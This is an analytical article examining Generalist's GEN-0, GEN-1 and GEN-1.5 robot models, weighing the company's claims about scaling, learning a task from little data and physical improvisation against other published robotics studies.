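In one experiment, Generalist pretrained versions of GEN-0 with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters and tracked their prediction error on a long task excluded from the training data. The smallest version soon stopped improving, while the larger ones kept improving. Generalist compares the smallest version's plateau to "ossification", a term from language-model research for what happens when pretraining leaves a network's parameters hard to change.

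Generalist describes a "phase transition" and suggests that physical skill demands a larger network than language does, since researchers had seen ossification in language models of only around 10 million parameters. Three model sizes are limited evidence for these claims. With no model between 1 and 6 billion parameters, the change could be sudden or gradual, and 6 and 7 billion are too close together to indicate what would happen at 20 billion. A more convincing and practical lesson is that a company that had tried only the 1-billion-parameter version might have decided that more data was useless.

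In a second experiment, Generalist took checkpoints (saved copies of the network) pretrained on different amounts of data and fine-tuned each on 16 sets of tasks at once. More pretraining lowered the prediction error on all 16 sets, and success rates on real robots also rose. Different people had recorded the pretraining data and the task data in different places, so the model couldn't have improved simply by seeing the same rooms twice. This is Generalist's best evidence for scale, because the comparison changed the pretraining data and kept the fine-tuning the same.

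### Why a lower error may not mean more finished boxes

Prediction error is an average over all the moments in a recording, but whether a box closes usually depends on a few of them. For example, a fold might take 1,200 actions, of which only 20 push a flap into its slot. A new model that halves the squared error on the other 1,180 actions and doubles it on those 20 would have almost half the average error, but it would probably ruin more boxes.

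Lin and colleagues (2024) saw this kind of mismatch on a real robot in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They taught the robot to grasp a bottle, tip it over a mug and put it down on a coaster, and compared two ways of fine-tuning the part of the network that processes images. LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, gave a lower prediction error than adjusting all the parameters (0.0049 against 0.0060). But the robot scored only 0.72 out of 1 with LoRA, compared with 0.90 with full fine-tuning.

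Prediction error tracked robot scores much more closely when the team kept the method the same and added data from new places with new objects. The correlation was then −0.98, although it weakened to −0.73 when they varied only the objects. *EgoScale* (2026), which pretrained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video, also found that prediction error strongly predicted robot performance. So prediction error seems to be a decent guide when a laboratory only adds data, but less trustworthy when it changes how it trains. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, Generalist added data and also changed its training.

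### Could more data explain the jump to 99%?

A scaling law for failures would be a better guide to GEN-1. In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) collected scaling results from a review of 327 papers and fitted the failure rate with a similar formula, plus a constant for failures that more data won't remove. Their average exponent for data was 0.276, and they give exponents between 0.446 and 0.844 for Lin and colleagues' work.

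The table applies these exponents to GEN-0's average failure rate of 36%, generously assuming that enough data could remove every failure.

| Exponent | Failure rate after growth to 500,000 hours | Growth in data needed for a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.276 (Sartor and Thompson's average) | 30% | 435,000 times |
| 0.446 (lowest from Lin and colleagues) | 27% | 3,100 times |
| 0.844 (highest from Lin and colleagues) | 21% | 70 times |

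Generalist's data grew by a factor of about 1.9. If failures follow a power law in the amount of data, the exponent would have to be about 5.8 for that growth alone to cut them from 36% to 1%. In 87% of the scaling studies that Sartor and Thompson reviewed, the exponent was between 0 and 1.

This is a rough calculation. Lin and colleagues measured the shortfall from a perfect score and counted places and objects instead of hours. Many of Sartor and Thompson's curves are fitted to very few points, sometimes only three, and a formula with three adjustable constants can fit three points closely even if the real pattern is different. Success rates can also change abruptly. If a robot keeps missing a slot by a fraction of a millimetre, a 6% improvement in accuracy might fix nearly all its failures. But GEN-0 is unlikely to have been that close to succeeding on boxes, phones and vacuums at once.

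Recent results from much larger datasets also point to slow gains. In *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), a robot attempting unfamiliar tasks succeeded 17.1% of the time after pretraining on 300 hours of data and 44.1% after 30,000 hours. A hundredfold increase in data thus cut its failure rate by about a third. The gains showed no sign of leveling off, and the robot improved in 19 of 20 groups of skills. The exception was using zippers, where two types of robot failed all 240 trials regardless of the amount of data.

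Learning precise tasks from demonstrations alone may take an especially large amount of data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found that the logarithm of the number of demonstrations needed rises linearly with 1/(P − c), where P is the tolerance and c is a constant for the task. If tightening the tolerance from 4 to 2 millimetres above c took ten times as much data, going from 2 to 1 would take another hundred times as much. Tucking in a cardboard flap is a precise task, so it would make sense for Generalist to look for improvements from sources other than more demonstrations.

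### What else changed

In its announcement of GEN-1, Generalist lists several changes besides scale: better pretraining methods, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new ways of running the model. It says the new pretraining methods get more out of the same computing power, and the other changes raise performance on individual tasks. No published experiment separates the effects of these changes from each other or from the effect of more data.

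The announcement also compares GEN-0 and GEN-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3, two OpenAI language models. GPT-3 became commercially useful for some tasks after OpenAI scaled up GPT-2's approach. But GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Generalist hasn't disclosed GEN-1's size or computing power, so readers can compare only the increase in data, which nearly doubled.

The from-scratch baseline averaged 19% and GEN-0 averaged 64%, so pretraining added about 45 percentage points to GEN-0's average. Because this compares GEN-0's pretraining with no pretraining, it doesn't measure what the next 230,000 hours added.

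Some of those 45 points may also come from learning to interpret images, which a network can do without any recordings of physical work. Lin and colleagues trained two versions of a bottle-pouring robot on about 1,800 demonstrations each. The robot scored 0.90 when its image-processing network had first been trained on ordinary images, and 0.03 when that network started from random values. A fairer test would compare GEN-0 with a model that starts with a network already able to interpret images but not trained on recordings from data hands.

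### How Generalist could separate the causes

Generalist could test how much of the improvement comes from pretraining by swapping parts between its two models. It would post-train and run GEN-0's pretrained network with GEN-1's methods, then post-train and run GEN-1's pretrained network with GEN-0's methods. If the first hybrid reached 95%, the improved pretraining would account for only the last few points. If the first stayed near 64% and the second reached 95%, pretraining would account for most of the improvement.

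The improvement might not split cleanly into a part from pretraining and a part from post-training. Suppose each hybrid succeeded 75% of the time. Better pretraining and better post-training would then each add 11 points alone, and the other 13 of the 35 points would appear only when Generalist combines them. This is plausible because reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on, and a robot that services a vacuum correctly on 2% of its attempts provides far fewer than one that succeeds half the time.

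The swaps would need no new pretraining, though the new methods might need some adjustment to work with the old network. Testing the two original systems and two hybrids 100 times each on each of three tasks would take 1,200 trials. At 40 seconds a trial, that is about 13 hours on one robot, plus the time to reset the objects.

Separating the effect of data from that of pretraining methods would cost far more. Generalist would have to pretrain four networks of the same size with the same computing power, one for each combination of old or new methods and 270,000 or 500,000 hours of data. A fifth run with more computing power would measure the effect of that increase. All five networks should then get identical post-training, and the tasks should be hard enough that the best system still fails fairly often.

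### Was Generalist first?

Generalist's claim that GEN-0 showed "for the first time that scaling laws exist in robotics" is wrong if taken literally. Lin and colleagues published power laws for robot handling in October 2024, more than a year before GEN-0, using over 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 robot trials. They recorded the demonstrations with UMI grippers, which are handheld devices similar to Generalist's data hands. Sartor and Thompson first posted their review in May 2024. In October 2025, a month before GEN-0, *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025) examined how pretraining on more human video affected a real robot's ability to pick up and place objects.

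GEN-0 does seem to have been new in its scale and breadth. Lin and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task, whereas Generalist pretrained one model on up to 270,000 hours of data and measured the benefit on 16 sets of tasks after fine-tuning. Generalist could more defensibly have claimed "the first scaling law for general robot pretraining at this scale". Two months after GEN-0, *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) also overreached. It reported higher success rates as robot data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, and called this the "first empirical evidence" of favourable scaling in real-world robot learning.

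Other groups' results make Generalist's curve more believable. EgoScale's error followed a very regular trend, and *UniWAM* (2026) found a similar one using up to 5,000 hours of robot data, plus an equal amount of human video in some runs. In both, each doubling of the data lowered the error by a fixed amount, whereas in Generalist's law each doubling lowers it by a fixed percentage. The two patterns look much alike over a limited range of data. Human video began to help UniWAM only at 1,000 hours, so a small pilot might have led its developers to abandon the video.

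The earlier work also raises a problem with measuring scale in hours. Lin and colleagues found that performance improved steadily with the number of different places and objects, but not with the number of demonstrations in the same places. With 16 places and 64 sets of objects, the pouring robot scored 0.78 after 800 demonstrations and 0.73 after 6,400. They had used 32 places, and estimated that a robot would need training data from 1,191, each with a different object, to score 0.99 at putting a computer mouse on its pad in an unfamiliar place.

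Generalist likewise says that diversity matters more than volume, but it hasn't said how many new homes, workplaces and objects the additional hours cover. The growth from 270,000 to 500,000 hours could therefore understate how much the dataset improved, if the new recordings are much more varied than the old ones, or overstate it, if many of them show the same workers repeating the same jobs.

### Does data matter without the right architecture?

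One objection to Generalist's emphasis on scale is that extra data is wasted if the network's design can't use it. GEN-0's smallest version, for example, stopped benefiting from data that the larger versions could still use. Extra parameters can also be wasted. When Lin and colleagues enlarged the image-processing part of their network in two steps, the robot's score rose from 0.66 to 0.81 and then to 0.90. When they enlarged the part that generates movements, the score rose from 0.88 to 0.90 and then fell to 0.83.

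Generalist largely agrees with the premise. According to *beyond world models*, the company itself designed GEN-1's architecture, its training and the way the model is run. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of waste, but it also means that GEN-1's results are partly due to its design. Generalist hasn't published results from training another company's architecture on its own data, so we don't know how much the design contributed.

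How a robot learns may matter as much as its network's design. Brad Porter, who founded the robotics company Cobot and previously ran robotics at Amazon, told Automated that robots need to be able to learn through trial and error. Porter wasn't discussing GEN-1, but its reinforcement learning is a form of trial and error. Practice produces data on what happens after the robot's own mistakes, which may never appear in another thousand hours of data from skilled people folding laundry.

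### Eight more months of pretraining

GEN-1.5 offers some evidence that Generalist hasn't reached the limits of pretraining. By August 2026, the company had been pretraining it continuously for more than eight months, and the model's prediction error on data kept out of training was still falling. Generalist says it continued training because every measure it tracked kept improving, and that it doesn't yet see the gains leveling off.

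Generalist also changed the architecture and algorithms during the run and credits those changes with "step-change gains", so the run doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Continuing to train a copy of the model with the original design and the same new data would have shown how much of the improvement came from longer pretraining.

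## How does GEN-1 learn a task from one hour of robot data?

In practice, more pretraining should mainly reduce the data each new task needs. In *beyond world models*, Generalist calls the amount of robot data a task requires X, and says it plans to lower X while raising performance. It would eventually like X to be zero, so that robots could do whole categories of unfamiliar tasks quickly and reliably. A nearer goal is 99% success across a broad range of tasks, with about an hour of robot data for each. GEN-1 has reached 99% with that much data on at least three tasks.

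The hour refers to recordings made on the robot. Generalist hasn't published how long it takes in total to unpack a robot and get it to fold boxes reliably with GEN-1.

### From the pretrained model to a working robot

GEN-1 does not control a robot during pretraining, so, as Generalist points out, both the robot and the task are new to it when adaptation begins. To fold a box, for example, it has to learn the arms' reach and delays as well as the order of the folds.

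Generalist first records about an hour of the robot doing the task. It doesn't say how, but teleoperation is the usual way. If folding a box takes 30 seconds, an hour of data can include 120 folds. Ideally, these would show the box at different angles and include a few springy flaps.

Generalist hasn't released its training software, but its process is probably similar to the one for openly available models. NVIDIA tells users of its GR00T N1 model to arrange their demonstrations as triplets of video, state (readings such as joint positions) and action. Users then check the format, fine-tune the model, connect it to the robot's controller and measure its success rate.

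Fine-tuning repeats the method of pretraining on batches of moments from the new recordings. Each adjustment of the parameters is a gradient step:

W_new = W_old − η∇L(W_old)

W stands for the network's parameters and L for its error on the batch. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the program moves the parameters the opposite way. The learning rate η sets how far they move. Generalist says earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of these steps for a new task.

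Then the staff run the robot and look for mistakes. Barry told Automated about a robot that couldn't quite stuff a hose into a foam pad because the demonstrations lacked one necessary action. Barry then spent about two hours doing only that action, trained a model overnight, and saw the robot do it the next day. Barry calls this "programming via data collection".

A robot can also pick up bad habits. If the demonstrator misses an object and then grasps it, nothing in imitation training marks the miss as a mistake. Barry says Generalist has accidentally trained robots that always missed once before picking the object up. Careless demonstrations do more harm in a small dataset, since 30 fumbled folds would be a quarter of our hour of data. But discarding every careless demonstration would also remove examples of how to recover.

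The last step refines the policy through practice. USC RASC, a robotics centre at the University of Southern California, explains that even minor changes to a task or its surroundings can make a pretrained robot model unreliable. Reinforcement learning on the real robot lets the model specialise in the conditions where it will work. Practice is also the most likely source of much of GEN-1's speed.

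### What the hour may leave out

Generalist doesn't say whether the hour of robot data includes the robot's own practice attempts, but the practice was probably additional. GEN-1 learned from experience to reach its speeds on boxes and phones. At GEN-0's pace of 34 seconds per box, an hour would allow about 106 attempts, with no demonstrations and no pauses. A policy that already succeeded 95% of the time would fail only about five times in that hour, which isn't much to learn from.

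Practice also takes people's time, because someone has to supply flat boxes and clear away ruined ones. USC RASC thinks robots must eventually improve without constant human feedback, since people can't provide enough demonstrations, labels and resets for every real environment. Generalist's "multimodal human guidance" presumably needs people as well, but the company doesn't say how many hours it takes.

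Barry spent two hours on the hose, twice the one hour in the headline claim, and fixed only one action. Those two hours may have produced far less than two hours of usable recordings, or the repair may have been for an earlier model, but Barry doesn't say. Still, the example suggests that most of the work in adapting a robot may be finding out what the first recordings missed.

Testing would also take at least an hour, because establishing a 99% success rate with 95% confidence requires 299 successful folds in a row at 12.1 seconds each. The engineers also need to mount the cameras, choose the robot's fingers and connect the controller.

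An hour of robot data was enough for the results that Generalist chose to show, but it may not be enough for the attempted tasks that fell short of 99%. Generalist expects to need less data per task as its pretrained models improve.

### How much less data does GEN-1 need than GEN-0?

GEN-0's best results, up to 99% in certain cases, needed all of Generalist's more than 550 hours of task data. Generalist also tested GEN-0 after fine-tuning it on only 5.6 hours.

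Generalist fine-tuned GEN-0 on many tasks at once, so these totals aren't directly comparable with GEN-1's hour for one task. Generalist doesn't say how many tasks the robot tests included, but my guess is 16 sets of tasks. Spread evenly over those, 5.6 hours would be 21 minutes per set and 550 hours would be about 34 hours per set. GEN-1's hour is much closer to the smaller amount, but its success rate matches GEN-0's best results with the larger one.

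In the only direct comparison, GEN-1 performed about as well as GEN-0 "in some tests" while using a tenth of the task data and a tenth of the fine-tuning steps. Suppose GEN-0 needed an hour of data to fold 81% of boxes correctly. GEN-1 would reach 81% with six minutes of data. We still wouldn't know how much data GEN-0 needs to reach 99%, which could be far more than ten hours. Generalist also doesn't say how many tests it ran or how many showed a smaller reduction.

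In its work on GEN-0, Generalist asked how much task data more pretraining could replace. As a rough calculation, suppose the error is proportional to P⁻ᵃT⁻ᵇ, where P is the amount of pretraining data and T the amount of task data. If *a* and *b* are equal, cutting T to a tenth without raising the error requires ten times as much pretraining data. But Generalist's pretraining data grew only about 1.9 times from GEN-0 to GEN-1. That growth could explain the whole reduction in task data only if *a* were nearly four times *b*, so better training methods probably account for some of it.

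### Why pretraining reduces the data needed

A network without pretraining has to learn everything from the same hour of data, including what a flap looks like, how closing the gripper holds it, and how far the card bends before it creases. A pretrained network mainly needs to learn which of its existing skills to use and how to carry them out with these arms.

Learning a task takes less information after pretraining, as a simplified example shows. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ways to handle a flap, and only one is right for this box. Finding it takes about ten yes-or-no answers, because log₂ 1,000 is about 10. If pretraining has already ruled out the 990 ways that crush or drop the card, only 10 remain, and three or four answers are enough. Demonstrations don't provide clear yes-or-no answers, but after pretraining each one has fewer possibilities to eliminate.

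The hardware also helps, because the robot's fingers are similar to those on the data hands, so the last few centimetres of a grasp look much as they did in pretraining. Generalist builds both the data hands and the robot's standard grippers. Barry told Automated that the company felt forced to do so because it couldn't find grippers that matched its method of recording. It buys its arms from other manufacturers because teleoperation had already shown that existing arms were good enough.

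### A new robot in a few days

Generalist's best example of adapting quickly to a new robot involves GEN-0. About a month before Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, invited Generalist to show GEN-0 on a new platform. The platform had two UR7e arms on a wheeled base from MiR, joined by a frame from Vention. Generalist agreed before the robot was built.

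The platform was packing phones two days after it arrived in the Boston-area office, according to Generalist. The team then shipped it to California, where it packed its first box within a day of arrival and the team had three full working days for final preparation. At the conference, staff unpacked the robot and switched it on. Generalist says it performed identically there and in the company's offices, without any data from the hall.

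The move to the hall tested only new surroundings, because the robot and the task stayed the same. Getting the platform to work in Boston was the test of a new robot. Generalist doesn't say how much data it recorded on the platform, but the team had two eight-hour days for both setup and recording, which allows at most 16 hours of data from one robot. The first working version therefore can't have needed hundreds of hours of new robot data. It may have relied on earlier recordings of the same task on other robots. Barry says Generalist's models have also run on iiwa arms and several partly humanoid robots.

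Generalist published no success rate for the demonstration, but visitors could watch it at any time of day, so a robot that often got stuck would have been hard to hide.

### New hands and tools

A new gripper changes the task more than a new arm does, because it changes how the robot touches things. In July 2026, Generalist reported that GEN-1 could use many end effectors besides its usual two fingers. The model had been pretrained on recordings with about 9,000 variations, then trained further for the new tools. Generalist's videos show a robot tightening four bolts with a power screwdriver, lowering eggs into water with tongs and mixing ingredients with a whisk. Each tool has its own difficulties. Tongs spring back, a peeler needs a controlled force along a path, and a tape dispenser requires the robot to control the tape's tension while placing it.

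To estimate how unfamiliar a tool is, Generalist measures how much fine-tuning changes the model:

ΔW = W_ft − W_0

W_0 contains the pretrained parameters, and W_ft contains the same parameters after fine-tuning. Generalist reports the size of the change, ΔW = W_ft − W_0, as a percentage. This is presumably ‖ΔW‖/‖W_0‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. For example, if a network had two parameters and fine-tuning moved them from (3, 4) to (3.3, 4.4), ‖ΔW‖ would be 0.5 and ‖W_0‖ would be 5, a change of 10%. For GEN-1, the changes ranged from 2.5% to 11.4%, and the screwdriver required a larger change than the tongs.

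The measure also shows where the changes occur. Training with the whisk changed the part of the network that processes sensor readings far more than training with the peeler did. Generalist suspects that the whisk's thin wires are hard to see, and suggests recording more data with thin tools to strengthen that part of the model.

The percentages are harder to interpret as a measure of difficulty, because more training steps or a higher learning rate can also move the parameters further, and Generalist doesn't say whether it kept these equal. A small change in important parameters can affect the robot more than a large change in others. Generalist also gives no success rates or hours of data for the new tools, so the videos don't show that GEN-1 can master a screwdriver after an hour.

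In another test, staff replaced the end effector mid-task and let the same model continue. The model switched to a movement that suited the new tool and still reached the goal. Generalist says that training on a mixture of tools forces the model to account for the one it sees. This is impressive, since a policy trained for a single gripper would probably keep making the old movements. But Generalist doesn't say whether the model had already trained on both tools, so the robot may have been switching between two skills it had already learned.

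### GEN-1.5 learns from one demonstration

GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, can attempt a short task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without any training on that task. The idea of teaching a robot by demonstration dates back to at least 1954, when the patent for Unimate, an early industrial robot, described teaching it by guiding its arm. According to Generalist, earlier learned systems could also follow a demonstration, but only for a limited set of tasks, objects or sensors.

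GEN-1.5 learns a task through in-context learning. A network's output depends on its parameters and its input, and in-context learning changes only the input. For example, a language model given a play's title and author, followed by a novel's title, can infer that it should name the novel's author. OpenAI's GPT-3 averaged about 45% on a broad set of language tasks after one example and about 65% after around 100.

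For GEN-1.5, the example is a recording of camera images, other sensor readings and movements. A person can make it with a pair of handheld grippers, or the staff can reuse one of the robot's own attempts. The staff drag the recording into the model's 30-second memory, and the robot starts immediately. A 12-second demonstration leaves 18 seconds for what the robot is currently seeing, but a one-minute demonstration wouldn't fit.

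Generalist tested ten tasks, including opening jars and zippers and taking money out of a wallet, and the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average. Generalist says it didn't put these tasks into the pretraining data, though similar actions may well occur in such a large dataset. It doesn't report running the robot with no demonstration or with the wrong one. Such a control would be useful because the robot could infer the task from the objects alone, such as a jar on an otherwise empty table.

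In some cases, the robot also copied a person who did the task with bare hands in front of its cameras. It also followed demonstrations made entirely in a simulator, although its pretraining contained no simulated data. When the staff gave it separate demonstrations of unzipping a pouch and taking out money, it connected the two actions with movements that appeared in neither demonstration.

Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, argues that a robot can't learn how to grasp or control an object from a few seconds of demonstration, only what to do now. That is why learning from one demonstration depends on pretraining. If the model had never learned to twist a lid, one demonstration wouldn't be enough. The article quotes Ted Xiao, who worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, calling this kind of learning the field's "holy grail" and GEN-1.5 the best result so far.

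Generalist didn't train GEN-1.5 to learn this way and isn't sure why it can. One possible explanation is that physical work is repetitive. Someone who peels one potato usually peels several, so a network can predict the next movement better by matching the current potato to the last one. It might then use a demonstration the way it uses the previous potato. Activities also tend to come in bursts, and a few are very common while many are rare. Researchers have linked this pattern to in-context learning in language models. One objection is that switching from a demonstration to the robot's own view creates a sudden jump in time that GEN-1.5 never encountered in training. Generalist could test the repetition explanation by pretraining a small model on recordings without the repeated cycles.

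eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* connects GEN-1.5 with an argument by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, that AI's next leap will come from agents that keep learning from the world around them. In-context learning fits that description only loosely, because the parameters don't change. When the demonstration leaves the model's memory, the new skill goes with it.

### Ten steps on five minutes of data

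GEN-1.5 can also learn a task more permanently through very little fine-tuning. After ten gradient steps on five minutes of data (about 50 demonstrations) per task, its average success rate was 83%, with a standard deviation of 9 points. Even one step on one minute of data produced a 66.5% success rate on a task the model hadn't trained on before. If that rate is simply successes divided by trials, there were at least 155 trials, since no smaller number gives a rate that rounds to 66.5%.

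In some cases, putting a demonstration in the model's memory worked better than taking one to five gradient steps on the same data. But Generalist says that in-context skills are generally more brittle. The fine-tuned models also handled new objects. One that had learned to twist the lid off a jar in ten gradient steps could open cups and bottles it had never seen.

Ten fine-tuning steps changed the parameters by less than 0.15%, and in a different direction for each task. Generalist takes this as a sign that fine-tuning slightly rearranges existing knowledge instead of building new skills. Ten steps at ordinary learning rates can't move a network very far, so the small change is convincing evidence only when combined with the 83% success rate. For the same reason, the 0.15% isn't directly comparable with GEN-1's changes of 2.5% to 11.4%, which probably came from much longer training.

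GEN-1.5 may also reduce the need for recordings made on a robot. GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data partly to learn how to control the arms. In at least one test, Generalist fine-tuned GEN-1.5 on five minutes of human demonstrations, and the model's one-shot prompts can also be human demonstrations. *TWIRL #2* imagined customers wearing recording devices during their chores for a few weeks before a robot arrived. With GEN-1.5, a few minutes of recording might be enough for a simple chore. Robot data in GEN-1.5's pretraining would help explain why the model can control a robot immediately, but Generalist doesn't say whether it included any.

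### Is immediacy worth the lower success rate?

GEN-1.5's one-shot policy fails on 41 of 100 attempts, while GEN-1 fails on about one in 100 on its best tasks. Which is more useful depends on how often the robot repeats the job. Suppose a person needs eight hours to record, train and test a policy that succeeds 99% of the time, and one minute to deal with each failure. Compared with a one-shot policy that succeeds 59% of the time, the 99% policy saves enough time on failures to make up for those eight hours after 1,200 repetitions. Compared with a policy that succeeds 83% of the time, it takes 3,000. A warehouse packing phones might reach that many repetitions in a day or two, but few people would reach it opening jars at home.

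Failures also add up in longer jobs. If a job has five steps and the robot can't retry, a success rate of 59% per step means it finishes only 7% of the time. At 83% per step, it finishes 39% of the time. To finish 99% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.8% per step.

The published results for GEN-1 and GEN-1.5 come from different tasks, so they can't show how quickly success rises with more data. Generalist presents a demonstration as a quick starting point that further training can refine. To measure how much further training a task needs, Generalist could give GEN-1.5 one demonstration of folding a box, then five minutes of data, then an hour, and count the correctly folded boxes each time.

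## Does GEN-1 improvise, and can that be kept in bounds?

An hour of demonstrations can't cover every way a robot might fumble a washer, but GEN-1 recovers from some mishaps with movements that nobody demonstrated for the task. Generalist calls this improvisation. The company gives examples but doesn't report how often the recoveries work, and it warns that unplanned movements can also be a liability.

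### A washer knocked loose

In the kitting task, the robot has to fit a washer into a slot. Generalist says that when a bump leaves the washer badly positioned in the gripper, the robot sometimes puts it down and grasps it again. The robot can also push the washer partway into the slot to hold it in place while it gets a better grip, or use its other hand to help turn the washer.

Roboticists call this use of the slot extrinsic dexterity, because the robot uses something outside its hand to do what fingers would otherwise do. A gripper that only opens and closes can't roll a washer between thumb and fingertips as a person can, so it needs a slot, a table or a second hand.

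Barry, who filmed one of the two-handed recoveries, told Automated that the team was hitting the robot with a hockey stick to get good footage. One blow left the washer askew, and the robot's other hand came in and straightened it in midair. Barry doesn't say how many blows the team filmed, or how many made the robot drop a washer.

Generalist had an earlier surprise with one of its first pretrained models. The team had taught a robot to pick up a small bag with its left hand and shake it, but on one attempt the robot used its right hand and still finished the job.

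Forbes describes a similar case, in which a robot was stuffing toy plants into plastic bags when one toy snagged halfway in. The robot grabbed the other side of the bag with its free arm, shook the toy down and put the bag back on the conveyor belt. The shake was new for this robot, whereas Barry's robot had already learned to shake the bag and its only new move was switching hands.

There is much less evidence of improvisation with crumpled cloth. Generalist says GEN-1 can recover, but doesn't describe the movements. Any set of shirt-folding demonstrations probably includes some smoothing and tugging, so without more detail we can't tell whether the robot improvised.

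### Physical commonsense

Generalist calls the ability behind these recoveries physical commonsense, which it defines as the "reactive, closed-loop intelligence behind acting in the real world", including an intuition for force, friction and uncertainty. People use it, usually without noticing, when they nudge a book on a tightly packed shelf sideways to make room for their fingers, or slide it to the edge before lifting it. A GEN-0 model did something similar when it nudged a Tic Tac container away from the wall of a bin so that the robot's fingers could fit around it.

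"Physical commonsense" resembles what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge in 1966, which people can use but struggle to put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. But naming the ability doesn't explain how a network acquires it.

GEN-1's improvisation most likely comes from its pretraining data. People wearing data hands miss, fumble and try again, and Generalist says its recordings capture these small corrections. A network that learns to predict the next movement therefore also learns what people do when an object hangs crooked in their grip. Clean demonstrations of the washer task may include hardly any examples of this.

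Closed-loop control lets the robot use this knowledge. After the bump, the camera images no longer look much like the demonstrations, but they resemble moments from pretraining when someone was about to drop something, so the most probable next movement is a correction. The robot doesn't need a separate program to detect the failure and choose a recovery.

Fine-tuning also has to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. Generalist found that GEN-1.5 improvised more when it had taken fewer fine-tuning steps, presumably because it stayed closer to its pretrained state. The long post-training that gets a robot to 99% on boxes may therefore also make it less resourceful when a box is torn. Generalist hasn't published a graph of recoveries against fine-tuning steps, which would show how serious this trade-off is.

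Practice may be a simpler explanation than improvisation for some of GEN-1's recoveries. If a washer slipped during practice and the robot happened to rescue it with its other hand, reinforcement learning would make that movement more likely to recur. The robot would then have learned the movement in training, even though no demonstration included it. Generalist doesn't say whether the washer policy had practised. It could test the effect of practice by knocking washers out of the robot's grip while it runs a version of the policy that learned only from demonstrations.

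Recordings of mistakes can also teach a robot to make mistakes, as Barry found with the robots that always missed once before grasping. *RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this with robots folding towels. A policy trained only on successful demonstrations succeeded 40% of the time. Adding raw recordings of failures followed by recoveries lowered the success rate to 0%, and cutting out the part that led to each failure brought it back to 40%.

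They got the best result, 70%, with more recovery data and a label on every movement. They labeled corrections 1 and movements that led to an error 0, and always ran the robot with the label set to 1. The same data without labels gave only 20%. The main real-robot tests had just ten trials per task, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the labels seem to matter a great deal. Generalist hasn't said whether it labels mistakes in its half a million hours of recordings.

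### How new are these movements?

Generalist says GEN-1's recoveries are "well outside the training distribution". This is believable if "training distribution" means the demonstrations for the task, and easy to check, because each task has only about an hour of robot data. After the surprise with the bag, Andy Zeng watched every minute of the recordings for that task and found nobody picking the bag up with the right hand.

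The claim is very doubtful if it includes pretraining. Suppose people used their other hand to straighten a small object only once every thousand hours. Half a million hours would still contain 500 examples, and the true number is probably far higher, since people do this whenever they turn a key the right way round. Barry believes the midair washer recovery isn't in the dataset, but says "I can't prove it to you", because nobody could watch it all.

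Swapping hands is also a fairly easy kind of novelty. The pretraining recordings show both hands at work, so the network may already have learned to pick up a bag with either one.

In an earlier post on physical commonsense, Generalist made a more careful claim about GEN-0, that its behaviours do "just a little more" than the post-training data would suggest. That description also fits the published evidence for GEN-1. The recoveries are still useful, because applying a movement learned from people to a washer, a slot and a pair of robot arms is what pretraining is for. But a robot that draws on familiar recoveries will cope best with familiar mishaps. It may not respond sensibly to a problem that people never have, such as a finger pad peeling off its gripper.

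### A banana, a dustpan and 1.9 million scenes

GEN-1.5 provides better evidence of novelty. Generalist fine-tuned it on five minutes of people brushing a block into a bowl, then gave the robot other tools. It used a banana like a brush to sweep the block in, and used a dustpan to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. In one attempt Li describes, the robot first pushed the blocks onto the dustpan with its free hand.

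The banana is long enough to sweep with, so the robot only had to change the demonstrated movement slightly. To use the dustpan, it had to get the block onto the pan, keep the pan level, carry it and tip it, a new sequence that copying the demonstrated sweep wouldn't have produced.

In other examples, robots improvised without a new tool. After a single fine-tuning step, a model trained to put a block in a bowl removed a sheet of paper covering the bowl, and sometimes put it back afterwards. When a Lego brick stuck to the robot's fingertips, the other hand pulled it off.

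Generalist ran a language search over 1,891,392 scenes from the pretraining data to look for precedents for the brushing task. It says the nearest matches bore little resemblance to what the robot did with the dustpan and that, as far as it knows, the data contain no dustpan used this way.

This is much better than relying on memory, but a language search can only find what the descriptions mention. If the scenes cover half a million hours, they average about 16 minutes each, and a short description can't list everything a person's hands did in that time. The same movement may also appear with a different object. For example, cooks push chopped onions onto the flat of a knife and tip them into a pan, which is close to the dustpan trick, but a search for sweeping or dustpans might miss it.

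Generalist could search for similar movements instead of similar words. Another test, which would take more compute, would be to pretrain a smaller model without any scenes of scooping and see whether it could still use the dustpan. Generalist gives no success rate for the banana or the dustpan, so it would also help to know how many attempts the robot made with each tool. None of this improvisation is automatically evidence of what GEN-1 can do, because Generalist says improvisation is more frequent and more sophisticated in GEN-1.5.

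### How to measure recovery

A buyer can't tell from a 99% success rate how well a robot recovers from problems. If something goes wrong on a fraction *p* of attempts, and the robot recovers from a fraction *r* of those problems, its failure rate is *p*(1 − *r*). A robot that fumbles 10% of boxes and recovers from 90% of the fumbles fails 1% of the time, and so does one that fumbles 2% and recovers from half. But in a warehouse where something goes wrong with 20% of boxes, the first robot would fail on 2% of boxes and the second on 10%.

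*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) defines the recovery rate as the share of failure events from which the robot gets back on track. In 320 trials on a cheap robot arm, recovery varied substantially between models. Some failures happened because the robot didn't detect an error, such as when it moved on to the carrying step after failing to pick up the object.

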